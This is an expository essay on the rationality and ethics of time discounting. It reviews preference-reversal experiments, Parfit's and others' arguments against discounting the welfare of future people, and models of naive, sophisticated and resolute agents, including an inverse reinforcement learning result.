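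The gap matters for public decisions. Suppose a government gives equal weight to two citizens, one who discounts at 1 per cent a year and one who discounts at 10 per cent. The average of their weights falls by 5.5 per cent in the first year but by only 1.5 per cent in the thirty-first, because by then the impatient citizen's weights are close to zero. The government will reverse its own decisions if it recalculates the average from scratch each year, but not if it keeps the weights it first gave to each date. Millner (2018) argues more generally that consistent collective choice becomes possible once we stop requiring time invariance. Callender mentions a growing group of economists who defend consistent hyperbolic discounting for individuals too, for example because a person's chances of survival depend on her age.

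### The case for time invariance

Anyone who wants to show that rationality requires a constant rate must therefore give a reason for time invariance. Callender builds what he considers the best available argument, although he goes on to reject it. It has two normative premises:

- An agent should not have preferences that others can exploit, so its preferences should be consistent.
- An agent should not have arbitrary preferences, such as preferences that depend on mere position in time, so its preferences should be time invariant.

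By Halevy's theorem the agent's preferences must then be stationary, and with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms its discount rate must be constant.

Callender explains the premise about arbitrariness by comparing it to Leibniz's worry that God would have to choose a place for matter in a space whose parts are all alike. Suppose a woman would wait a week for an extra $10 in 2026 but not in 2031, though her circumstances are the same in both years. It is hard to see what reason she could give for treating two identical weeks differently. The premise also has support from outside economics, since philosophers from Sidgwick to Derek Parfit have denied that position in time matters in itself.

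The argument for a constant discount rate also seems to forbid discounting altogether. If position in time can't matter, it is unclear why an agent may care less about tomorrow than about today.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* partly answers this by distinguishing two ways of locating an event: as past, present or future, or as before or after some other event. "Carter's presidency is in the future" was once true and is now false, whereas "Nixon was president before Carter" is true whenever anyone says it. Neutrality about past, present and future requires an agent's ranking of two outcomes to stay the same as time passes, which is consistency. Neutrality about position on the calendar requires the ranking to stay the same if we shift the outcomes and the agent by the same amount of time, which is time invariance. Together these imply stationarity,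 without any appeal to exploitation by traders.

Both kinds of neutrality defined in the manuscript allow the agent to care about the length of time between two outcomes. The agent may demand 5 per cent more for each year between them, or 50 per cent, or nothing extra. Forcing the rate to zero requires a stricter condition, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car if it comes in a hundred years and the blue one comes today. The manuscript suggests that an argument for this condition would have to criticise the content of preferences, which economists have generally refused to do.

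So a constant rate is a middle position between moving weights of any shape and no discounting at all. But the support from philosophers is weaker than it looks. The manuscript quotes John Rawls, who denied that coming sooner or later can by itself give anyone a good reason to care more or less about a thing. An exponential discounter who picks a reward in 2030 over an equal one in 2031 does so only because it comes earlier. Rawls's principle does imply time invariance, but it also rules out her preference, so she can't use it to defend a constant rate above zero.

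The other problem with time invariance is that calendar dates matter to people. People have birthdays and grow old, and someone who expects to be dead in 2080 has good reason to give little weight to her own comfort in that year. The manuscript favours a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, which counts these facts as part of the outcome. Champagne on Strotz's birthday is then a different good from champagne the next day, with a higher utility, and we can apply time invariance to the remaining preferences.

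This works, but it leaves the view with little content. If utilities may depend on dates, we can describe any agent with positive fixed weights as discounting at any constant rate we like. For example, the agent with a hyperbola anchored to 2026 gives a doughnut in 2036 a weight of 0.50, while a constant factor of 0.9 a year would give it 0.35. So we can say that the agent discounts at that constant rate but likes doughnuts 1.43 times as much in 2036 as in 2026. If we make a similar adjustment for every other year, its choices stay the same. Under this description the anchored agent meets the standard, so requiring a constant rate adds nothing to requiring consistency.

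If utilities may not depend on dates, the standard does exclude the anchored agent. But that agent keeps to its plans and no trader can money-pump it, so the only remaining objection is that its concern for particular dates is arbitrary. The argument from broken plans therefore singles out a constant rate only among agents that care about delay but not about dates, though for those agents it is a strong argument.

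### What the experiments test

Researchers usually trace the finding that people violate stationarity to a 1981 paper by Richard Thaler, *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*. Psychologists and economists have often reported that people discount hyperbolically, and many have concluded that people are inconsistent. Most of the experiments can't support that conclusion, because each person answers questions like the near and distant choices in the table above on a single day. To find out whether a person will also reverse her preference, the experimenter has to offer her the revisited choice four weeks later.

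Few have done so, partly because it takes more work and partly because anyone who takes time invariance for granted will predict the reversal from the first day's answers.

The prediction can easily fail. Halevy suggests that some participants don't trust the experimenter at first. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the experimenters will make no payments after the first day. On that day she compares a certain $100 with an 80 per cent chance of $110, worth $88 on average, and takes the $100. For the distant choice she compares $80 with $88 and prefers to wait. Four weeks later the experimenters return with the money, so she no longer doubts them and waits for the $110 as she planned. Her answers on the first day look like hyperbolic discounting, but she hasn't reversed her preference and may not discount at all.

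(The famous experiments in which children could have a small treat immediately or a larger one if they waited are still further from the point. As Callender notes, the experimenter didn't tell the children how long the wait would be, so they were dealing with uncertainty about its length.)

Halevy did make the second visit, to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whom he could reach at their weekly tutorials without putting them to extra trouble. Each student filled in lists of choices between $100 and a payment of $99 to $110 one week later, in one-dollar steps, and similar lists for $10. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured her patience. In the main experiment, students chose on the first day between payments due in the fourth and fifth weeks, and later chose again. A coin toss determined which choice would count, so they had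 reason to take both seriously. In a follow-up with a five-week gap, he didn't tell the students in advance that they would choose again. The table gives his results for the $100 lists.

| Conditions that the student's answers satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Follow-up (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
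| Consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48 per cent) were consistent. The figure is almost 60 per cent if we ignore differences of one dollar, which might mean only that a student was indifferent. A test on a single day would have misclassified 40 of the students, because 25 of the 66 whose answers were stationary later changed their minds, and 15 of the 51 whose answers were not stationary kept to their first answer. Only those 15 of 51 students who violated stationarity were consistent in the main experiment, and only 3 of 25 in the follow-up, so Halevy's data don't support Callender's suggestion that perhaps most such people turn out to be consistent. Non-stationary answers make a reversal more likely but don't establish that one will happen.

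The textbook hyperbolic discounter is time invariant and less patient about immediate payments than about distant ones. Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 in the follow-up fitted that description. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became less patient when the payment was immediate and 24 became more patient, a split that Halevy could not distinguish statistically from an even one.

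Some of them may have needed money. Halevy found 25 students who took every immediate payment on one of the $100 lists, however large the later payment was, and only 4 of these gave time-invariant answers. A student who is short of cash this week and comfortable next month will look impatient now and patient later, even if the way she discounts utility hasn't changed.

Janssens, Kramer and Swart tested this explanation in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2017) among people for whom shortage of cash is a much greater problem. They asked 240 participants in rural Nigeria to divide up to ten vouchers between an earlier date and a later one, with vouchers usually worth more on the later date. Each participant divided one set between the next day and a month later, and another between two months and three months later. Two months later, when the earlier date for the second set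 was the next day, they asked the participants to divide that set again. No vouchers were paid on the day of the decision, which reduces the problem of trust.

They found that 43.4 per cent of the participants changed their division of the second set and so violated consistency. This includes 24.2 per cent who also violated stationarity. The other 19.2 per cent had given stationary answers on the first day. These people had less access to informal credit than the other participants, and had lost more wealth over the period. If they hadn't expected the loss, they were responding to news and so don't count as dynamically inconsistent. If they had expected it, they might still have divided the vouchers differently each time because an extra voucher was more useful on one date than another. As with Ramsey's saver, choices about money show how an agent discounts utility only if we know how much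 the money is worth to her at each date.

A different explanation for the hyperbolic pattern is that people find the arithmetic hard. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, recruited 500 people online and gave them two kinds of task. In one, they valued delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months. In the other, they valued immediate payments described in a complicated way, such as "$50 shrunk 12 times" by 4 per cent each time. That payment is worth $30.64 whatever a person's time preference, and anyone who values it differently loses money.

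The participants made hyperbolic choices anyway. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, as if they discounted the first steps steeply and the later ones hardly at all. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the tasks without delay, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve further steps, or 86 per cent as fast. People who made larger errors in one task tended to give similar answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.34, which is high for research on discounting but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

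Enke and colleagues then asked another 645 people how sure they were that their choices about delayed payments reflected their true valuations. For those with doubts, the implied annual discount rate at a delay of one month was about 4.5 times the rate at seven years, compared with only about twice for those without doubts. Among choices that people were sure of and repeated when asked again, the decline in the rate was a tenth as large as among the rest. These payments were hypothetical, but doubt was also linked to hyperbolic choices among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year. Choices became more hyperbolic when the researchers made the task harder, for instance by writing $40 as an algebraic expression.

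If this is right, many people who appear to discount hyperbolically may have an exponential discount function that they apply badly. Defenders of the standard view could then say that people aim for a constant rate but make mistakes. The evidence doesn't establish this, because arithmetic errors are compatible with many preferences, including a preference not to discount at all.

Enke and colleagues recommend that researchers measure a special attraction to immediate money by keeping the gap between two payments the same and moving both into the future, rather than by inferring it from the shape of the curve. Their results suggest that difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't distort this comparison in the same way. When a person makes both the near and distant choices on a single day, comparing them tests only stationarity.

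## The view that distance and delay should carry no weight

An agent that gives all times equal weight and one that halves the value of everything with each week of delay both discount at a constant rate, so tests of consistency can't be used to distinguish them. People who think distance and delay should carry no weight object instead to what the discounter cares about. In their view, she treats some people, or some parts of her own life, as less important for no good reason.

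Sidgwick applied this view, which philosophers call temporal neutrality, to a single life. He thought that his feelings next year should matter as much to him as his feelings in the next minute. Ramsey was writing about generations, so when he called discounting indefensible, he meant that it was unjust to other people. Someone can hold either view without the other. For example, a smoker may be entitled to neglect his own old age even if a government isn't entitled to neglect other people's grandchildren.

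Neutrality still leaves room for discounting money and goods. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, sets out the formula that economists take from Ramsey:

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here r is the rate at which a society should discount future consumption, δ is the yearly rate of pure discounting, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A neutralist sets δ to zero, but if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1.5, she still discounts future consumption at 3 per cent a year.

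In a dispute over climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent and Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1 per cent. Stern's figure allowed only for the risk that humanity dies out. After two centuries, Nordhaus's rate leaves 5 per cent of the original weight and Stern's leaves 82 per cent.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Smartt (2022) names Adam Smith, Sidgwick, Rawls and Parfit as philosophers who have held that preferences about time shouldn't be arbitrary. The argument is that an agent should not treat two things differently unless they differ in some way that matters, and that coming sooner doesn't matter in itself.

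In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, the philosopher Preston Greene imagines someone who can have one cookie now or two tomorrow. She allows for the chance that the two won't arrive or will go stale, and still expects more pleasure from waiting, but she takes the one cookie because it comes sooner. Greene thinks she is irrational, because she accepts what she herself expects to be a worse life, and does so for an arbitrary reason.

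The same argument applies to other people, because being born later doesn't make a person less needy or less deserving. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) quotes the philosopher Simon Caney, who compares discrimination by date of birth with discrimination by race or gender.

Callender objects that the argument has no real targets, since nobody prefers an option purely because it is sooner. Anyone who chooses between now and later is also ageing, may die in the meantime, and lives in a world where things decay. Greene replies that a preference can have several reasons, one of them bad. Suppose you choose a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give you food poisoning. The low price doesn't make the likely food poisoning a sensible reason. One can test whether a reason matters by asking if the preference would change without it.

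This reply seems right, but it leaves open how often nearness itself influences people. Greene agrees with Callender that experiments have not settled that question. Smartt also thinks Callender gives too little reason for rejecting the argument.

Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson think it can be rational to prefer the sooner of two equally good things. Their critics answered that if two options are equally good, there is a reason to be indifferent between them. In *Pure Time Preference*, Lowry and Peterson (2016) reply that equal values merely cancel out, like equal weights on kitchen scales. On their view, a person who prefers a swim today to an equally good swim next month isn't going against any reason.

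That may well be true, but someone who uses time only to break ties has a discount rate of zero. A discounter goes further and prefers a swim today to a *better* swim next month.

Marginal Revolution's blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who badly wants the New York Knicks to win a title in 2022 and thinks a title in 2030 would not be nearly as good. A utilitarian who aims to satisfy people's preferences has to count this preference even if it is irrational, since caring about the Knicks at all is irrational too. But this doesn't show that the fan has good reason for his preference, or that the utilitarian may discount the preferences of fans who aren't born yet.

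Greene concludes that if we can never criticise the content of a preference, people may discount however they like, and if we sometimes can, they shouldn't discount at all. A constant rate above zero has no special standing in either case. But the fact that some preferences can be criticised doesn't by itself show that discounting is wrong. Someone might think it foolish to want food poisoning and still see nothing wrong with wanting a cookie now rather than later, so the neutralist has to argue specifically against preferring what is nearer.

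Greene allows one possible exception, for people who live for ever. Suppose such a person is saving up for a splurge that gets slightly better the longer she waits. If she gives every date equal weight, it is always better to wait, and she never splurges. To avoid this, Greene might permit her a very slight bias towards the near future.

### Parfit's comparison with space

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), an essay on policies whose effects last for centuries, makes the most influential case against discounting other people's welfare. *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit 1981) had already presented part of that case in shortened form. Parfit takes the usual reasons for discounting one by one and argues that in each, time merely stands in for something else.

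| Reason for discounting | What actually matters | Where a yearly rate goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later effects are less certain | Probability | Some predictions are more likely to be true of the further future |
| We can reinvest earlier benefits | Lost returns | Nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of a beautiful landscape |
| Later people will be richer | How well off they are | Some of our successors may be poorer |
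| Otherwise we would have to sacrifice too much | The size of the sacrifice | Preventing a large, late disaster may cost no more than preventing a small, early one |
| We owe more to our own kin | Kinship | The sixteenth generation is hardly more distant from us than the fifteenth |

(He also considers the argument that a democracy should discount if its voters do. He replies that a majority might want an aggressive war, and this wouldn't make the war right.)

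His example of lost returns is a policy that will cause genetic deformities. Suppose $100,000 would compensate an affected child. At 5 per cent interest, the government must set aside about $95,000 now for a child born next year, but only $38,000 for one born in twenty years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad for the child. If the government isn't going to pay compensation, the difference in cost is irrelevant. An official who has built that difference into a discount rate may overlook this and keep treating the later child as less important.

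The comparison with space comes at the end of the essay and has four steps:

1. Remoteness in time roughly goes together with things that matter, such as uncertainty and weaker ties.
2. So does remoteness in space. Our families often live in the same building as us, and most of our fellow citizens live nearer than most foreigners.
3. Nobody concludes that we may care less about the effects of our acts at some percentage per yard. We consider the ties and the uncertainty directly.
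4. We should do the same with time.

At 1 per cent per yard, a person a mile away would count for about one 48-millionth as much as a person beside you. A defender could choose a gentler rate, such as 1 per cent per thousand miles, but Parfit's objection would still apply. Your sister in Australia matters more to you than a stranger next door, but any rate based on miles alone would give the stranger more weight.

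The comparison doesn't prove that time is irrelevant, since time and space might differ in some important way, but a person who discounts for one and not the other should be able to say what the difference is.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

Parfit gives the argument from kinship more credit than the others. Most people think that parents may favour their children over strangers, and perhaps their grandchildren to a lesser degree. He has two objections to turning this into an ordinary discount rate. Concern for kin should level off after some number of generations, but a constant rate keeps reducing it forever. And kinship shouldn't affect how we count grave harms. If a government expects its nuclear tests to kill several people, it would be wrong to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners. *Against the social discount rate* (Cowen and Parfit, 1992)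 reprinted a later version of this discussion, and the philosopher John Broome treated Parfit's remarks as enough to dismiss the argument from kinship.

Mogensen cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status. He argues that, in the same way, a generation could give more weight to its children than to its remote descendants without insulting the descendants. This is a good answer to Caney, whose comparison with racial discrimination assumes that giving a person less weight means giving her a lower moral status.

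Mogensen answers the point about grave harms with a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people think diverting the trolley is permissible. If the one person is your own child, you have a much stronger reason not to divert it, so kinship seems to matter even when lives are at stake. The case is less helpful to a government that wants to move its tests, because having a stronger reason not to kill your own child doesn't make it permissible to kill someone else's.

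Mogensen accepts that concern for kin must level off. In his view, kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, so a descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. If we discounted people 500 years from now at 1.5 per cent a year, then to be consistent with our treatment of the living we would have to put one of our own ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today, which he finds excessive.

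A discount rate that falls with delay leads to preference reversals if each generation measures delay from its own time. Mogensen replies that a society is not a single person. When two people disagree, neither is inconsistent, and later generations are different people with different children.

He admits that kinship justifies less discounting than economists usually want. Suppose citizens of a rich country must choose between helping poor people abroad today and protecting poor people abroad from climate change a century from now. They are equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives them no reason to discount.

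As a remedy, Mogensen suggests asking what humanity as a whole should do. If two mothers can together rescue exactly two of three drowning people, they should rescue their two children, one from each family, although neither mother has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third person. Likewise, the people now alive might together have a special reason to favour the next generation, because its members are their children. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it is the kind of group that can act.

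Even if Mogensen's argument succeeds, the weights depend on kinship and not on time. An agent that followed the argument exactly would weight people by how closely they are related to the agent and use dates only as a rough guide to kinship, which Parfit could mostly accept.

### Nearness in time as a relationship

Lloyd defends the stronger claim that nearness in time, in itself, always strengthens some duties. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and another will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can deactivate only one. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save the 5,000. If duties grow in proportion to the number of lives, a discount rate of only 0.26 per cent a year would justify that choice.

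The survey evidence is mixed. Shane Frederick found in 2003 that 64 per cent of respondents thought a death from pollution next year was as bad as one in a hundred years. Lloyd points out that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme must save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 per cent. But he worried that the question prompted people to discount, and that they doubted whether anyone would save the later lives.

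Neutralists sometimes explain such answers as failures of imagination. The economist A. C. Pigou said that people who discount their own futures have a defective "telescopic faculty". Lloyd finds this explanation less convincing in the bunker case, where we can stipulate that the two towns are alike in every other way, and 6,000 strangers are no harder to picture than 5,000. He also cites a survey in which people who were more impatient about their own rewards were less inclined to discount in public policy, which suggests that the two attitudes have different causes.

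Lloyd's positive argument treats nearness as a relationship, like friendship or shared nationality. A person's "region of moral concern" at a given moment consists of all the events she could still affect. The woman in the bunker now and the residents of the first town five days from now can affect nearly all the same events. By the time the second missile is due, seventy years of those events will be over, so its potential victims share less of her region. Lloyd suggests that she has a stronger duty to help people who share more of it.

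This also gives him an answer to Parfit's comparison. Suppose she could save either a person in the next street or a person in Australia, and both will be in danger on the same future date. She can already affect anything that either of them could affect after that date. She therefore shares all of each person's region, and the regions are the same size, so distance in space makes no difference to her duty.

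Duties to people whom she can no longer physically affect are an exception, such as a duty not to destroy the work an artist is making at this moment. For these duties, distance in space does reduce the shared region, but only slightly. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so she would discount a man on the Moon less than a neighbour four seconds from now.

Lloyd has found a real difference between time and space, but it probably can't support much discounting. He admits that he can't yet define how much regions overlap when they may be infinite. His argument also covers only people who have duties themselves. If the two towns were stables of horses, his argument would give the woman no reason to put the nearer one first. Her relationship with the residents is also weak compared with friendship, since they need never have done anything for one another.

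One could also accept Parfit's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Many people think they must help an injured cyclist in front of them but needn't do as much for someone equally badly hurt abroad. Lloyd mentions that the philosopher Frances Kamm has argued in detail that distance matters morally. If distance in space weakens a duty, perhaps distance in time does too.

However, the cyclist differs from the person abroad in ways besides distance. You can see her, you know that your help will work, and you may be the only person who can give it. To isolate distance, suppose you can stop only one of two landslides by pressing a button. One threatens 5,000 people ten miles away and the other 6,000 people a thousand miles away. Most people would probably save the 6,000.

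A weaker duty to help distant people wouldn't make it less wrong to harm them. A factory owner who gives only to local charities still must not poison a distant river. Lloyd notes that several writers, including Cowen and Parfit, have insisted on this distinction between helping and harming for time, but he leaves open whether the duty to help and the duty not to harm should have the same discount rate. The answer matters a great deal in climate policy, because a country that emits greenhouse gases harms later people as well as failing to help them.

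### One life against a billion

Neutralists also object to how many later deaths one death today would balance under discounting. The table gives these numbers. The weight of a later death is divided by one plus the rate for each year of delay, except in the last row, which uses the hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.1t), where t is the delay in years.

| Discounting | 100 years | 400 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
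| 5 per cent a year | 131 | 299 million | about 8 × 10²¹¹ |
| 1.5 per cent a year | 4.4 | 386 | about 5 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 0.1 per cent a year | 1.1 | 1.5 | 22,000 |
| Hyperbolic | 11 | 41 | 1,001 |

If we instead multiply by 0.95 for each year, one person tortured today outweighs 168 people tortured a century from now. Parfit wrote that at 5 per cent one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct number is about 285 million, and it reaches a billion about 25 years later, but this correction barely weakens the objection to discounting.

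Governments don't always discount in this way. Arrow (1997) observed that rules for nuclear waste require a very small probability of leaks over ten thousand years, which implies almost no discounting, since even a modest rate gives practically no weight to deaths beyond a few hundred years. The regulators may never have considered a discount rate, so the rules are better evidence that they cared about the distant future than that they held a particular view on discounting.

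An agent that prefers to save one person today over a billion people in the distant future can still have coherent preferences and carry out all its plans. The argument works only on someone who finds that preference monstrous. It is also strongest against discounting at a constant rate, the form that economists consider rational. At any constant rate above zero, one life today outweighs a billion lives far enough in the future, and at ten thousand years the hyperbolic discounter gives a life more weight than even Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent does.

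Lloyd accepts the argument against constant discount rates but still supports discounting. He thinks the weight on later lives should fall towards a minimum above zero. In his view, nearness strengthens a general duty to save people, which remains however far away they are. If that minimum is 0.5, one person today can never outweigh more than two people at any later date.

But weights of this shape lead to reversals if the agent measures delay from the present, as Lloyd does. Suppose the weight at a delay of t years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95ᵗ, and the strength of a duty is this weight times the number of lives. When the first missile is about to fire, the woman's duty to the 5,000 has strength 5,000 and her duty to the 6,000 has strength 3,083. Forty years earlier, the strengths would have been 2,821 and 3,011, so she would have planned to save the larger town. She could avoid the reversal by attaching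 the weights to calendar dates, but then she would no longer be responding to nearness.

Lloyd answers that duties can change predictably even for a perfectly moral person. He imagines a man, married to an archaeologist, who is setting up a charitable foundation. A reliable oracle tells him that his wife will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. The man has a moral reason now to write a charter that commits the money permanently to a museum of his wife's discoveries. Later he will have a moral reason to spend it on cancer research, but the charter will prevent him from doing so.

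In that story a death and a marriage come between the two sets of duties, whereas in the bunker the only change is that the dates get closer. The comparison will therefore persuade only people who already accept that nearness in time is a relationship. Mogensen's defence of inconsistency doesn't help either, because the woman is one person, not a series of generations. On Lloyd's view, she would have a moral reason to lock the controls forty years early, so that she could save only the larger town, and a moral reason to break the lock on the last day.

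## The view that shifting preferences are permissible

On Lloyd's view, the woman in the bunker makes no mistake at either date. Some philosophers similarly hold that people who discount their own futures can change how they rank two dated outcomes as the dates approach without being irrational. These philosophers have to explain why it doesn't matter that such people abandon their plans, or that a trader could charge them for doing so.

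### Three responses to the same trader

The agent in the money pump, with weights of 1/(1 + t), paid 0.1 on day 0 to exchange 10 units on day 10 for 15 on day 11, then paid another 0.1 on day 10 to change back. It was naive, in that at each date it took the first step of the plan it then ranked best and assumed it would carry out the rest.

Strotz had already seen that people who foresee their changes of mind can plan around them, and the economists Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond developed the idea. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later, takes that prediction as given, and picks the best option available. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even when it no longer ranks that plan best.

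On day 0 the sophisticated agent wants the 15, but it knows that on day 10 it would pay to change back, so paying the first fee would gain it nothing. It refuses the first offer, and the trader has no exchange to undo. The resolute agent pays the first fee, refuses the second offer and waits for the 15. The table shows the value of each outcome under each date's weights, excluding any fee already paid.

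| Agent | Outcome | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 on day 10, minus two fees | 0.80 | 9.9 |
| Sophisticated | 10 on day 10, no fees | 0.91 | 10 |
| Resolute | 15 on day 11, minus one fee | 1.15 | 7.5 |

The naive agent does worse than the sophisticated one by the weights of either date. So an agent loses both fees in this trade only if it is naive and its preferences shift.

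Foresight doesn't always help, though. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she counts a Thursday unit as worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but on Tuesday only 0.2. On Monday a trader offers her 30 more units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units, and she accepts. On Tuesday he offers her 10 more units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units, and she accepts again. She ends up with 50 on each day.

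Ahmed remarks that Alice would accept both offers even if she foresaw them. Tuesday's offer will arrive whatever she does on Monday, and she will take it. If she refuses Monday's offer, she will therefore end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, which by Monday's weights is worth 86 Wednesday units. If she accepts it, she will end up with 50 on each day, which is worth 90. So a sophisticated Alice accepts the first offer, and loses 10 units on each day.

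Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by her own weights if she accepts her offer, whatever the other does, but both would rather that neither accepted than that both did. Two people in this position could sign a contract, but Alice on Monday can't do that with Alice on Tuesday unless something will hold her to it on Tuesday.

In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) reports a reply by the philosophers Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden, who think that a sure loss reveals irrationality only if the agent at some moment controls all the choices that produce it. On Monday Alice controls only the first choice. If she could make both at once, she would accept the first offer and refuse the second, and the trader could not exploit her. This is a fair defence of Alice on each day taken separately, but whether it defends her over both days depends on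 whether a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it.

### Equilibrium between one's present and future selves

Lattimore and Hutter ask what an agent should do if it knows exactly how its weights will change. They treat the problem as a game with a different player at each step. A plan is an equilibrium if no player can do better under its own weights by changing its action while the others keep to the plan.

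In their example, the agent at step 1 gives steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take 4 units immediately, which it values at 8, or take 1 unit and go on to step 2. There it can take 3 units immediately and nothing afterwards, or 1 unit immediately and 3 at step 3. By the step 1 weights, going on is worth 5 if it takes the 3 units at step 2 and 9 if it waits. But at step 2 it will give steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1, so it will value the immediate 3 units at 9 and waiting at only 6, and it won't wait. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4 units at step 1. A naive agent goes on, expecting to wait, and ends up with an outcome worth 5 by the step 1 weights.

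If a problem has a last step, working backwards from it always yields an equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium also exists when the future is endless, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step and the expected value of what remains shrinks towards zero. They cut the future off at a late step, find an equilibrium for the shortened problem, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. From the resulting plans, one can always pick a sequence whose members agree on more and more of the early steps. This sequence approaches a plan that is an equilibrium for the endless problem, because the rewards beyond the cut-off matter less and less.

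This stops the sliding-horizon agent that looked two steps ahead from putting off collecting its growing reward forever. One equilibrium is to collect at any even-numbered step and wait at any odd-numbered one. At step 1 the agent waits because it knows it will collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it collects because it predicts that it would wait again at step 3, and it cares about nothing after step 3.

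There is exactly one other equilibrium, in which the agent collects at odd-numbered steps and so gets 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1, which moves first, could choose the better of the two. But they admit that in general different equilibria can have different values and that it isn't clear how the players would settle on one. They count this as a reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

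Sophisticated agents also respond to temptations that they never give in to. Suppose that in the example with three steps, the quick reward at step 2 is 1 unit instead of 3. The agent will now wait at step 2, so at step 1 it goes on and gets the plan worth 9. In both versions, it can take 4 units at once, and the sequence 1, 1, 3 lies ahead. It takes the 4 units in the original version and the sequence in the new one, although the only difference is the size of a reward that it never collects. An agent with a single fixed list of weights would rank those two options the same way in both versions.

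*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) applies the three types of agent to learning a person's preferences from her behaviour. Its example is a gym. Before discounting, joining is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and the benefit at the step after that is worth 30. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10, or 1, at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15, or −1, so she would rather go home. The naive person joins and never exercises. The sophisticated person doesn't join, and the resolute person joins and exercises.

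They prove that, whatever the discount function, all three types of policy exist in any problem certain to end within a fixed number of steps. If the discount rate is constant, the three are the same. The resolute agent may also need to keep track of time, because its action in a given situation can depend on how long ago it started.

Skalse and Abate then show that a program which watches a person's choices often can't learn enough about her rewards to work out what she should do under a different discount function, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose she gives the next step half the weight of the present one. Entering a shop might bring her no reward at either step, or it might bring her a reward of −1 now and 2 at the next step, whatever she does there. She values both possibilities at zero, so she behaves the same way in either case. An adviser who thinks she should give the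 next step 0.9 times the weight of the present one would value the first possibility at zero and the second at 0.8, but can't tell from her choices which is true.

So anyone who wants to correct a hyperbolic discounter by working out what she would choose at a constant rate will usually need to know more than how she behaves. (The same difficulty arises between two constant rates, if the adviser's differs from hers.)

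Sophistication also has a drawback for the agent itself. The sophisticated agents above settled for 8 when they wanted 9, for the 10 when they wanted the 15, and for no gym when they wanted to be fit. Each agent could have carried out the better plan and, at the start, would have been glad to know that it would. Unless it pays someone to bind it, or perhaps rewrites its own preferences, it must give up that plan.

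A resolute agent avoids this disadvantage. It behaves exactly like an agent with fixed weights anchored to the day it started. But on day 10 the anchored agent still wants the 15, while the resolute agent now wants the 10 and waits anyway, so it needs some reason to act on a preference it no longer has.

### Whether earlier preferences have authority

Callender doubts that there is a reason for today's preferences to match yesterday's. If someone says she bought a bright orange car because she preferred one ten years ago, she will seem odd rather than rational. Her tastes, knowledge and values may have changed since then. He thinks that requiring her preferences to match puts too much weight on her having predicted these changes correctly.

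A defender of consistency could say that only ultimate preferences have to stay the same. On this view, someone who used to like coffee ice cream and now likes chocolate has always wanted the flavour she would enjoy most. Hedden considers this principle and rejects it. Callender objects that it would make the consistency standard useless to social scientists, since whatever a person does, we could attribute to her some unchanging underlying preference.

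But the hyperbolic discounter isn't much like the buyer of the orange car, because nothing need change for her except the date. She can already work out from her current weights that she will pay to undo the exchange she is about to make. Callender concedes that a person who will have changed little by the time she acts should not adopt preferences that would sabotage her own plan. Someone who sets an alarm for work, for example, will be almost the same person in the morning, with the same need for an income. He suspects that such cases are rare, but they may not be, since people who break diets or switch off alarms typically do so within hours or days of making the plan.

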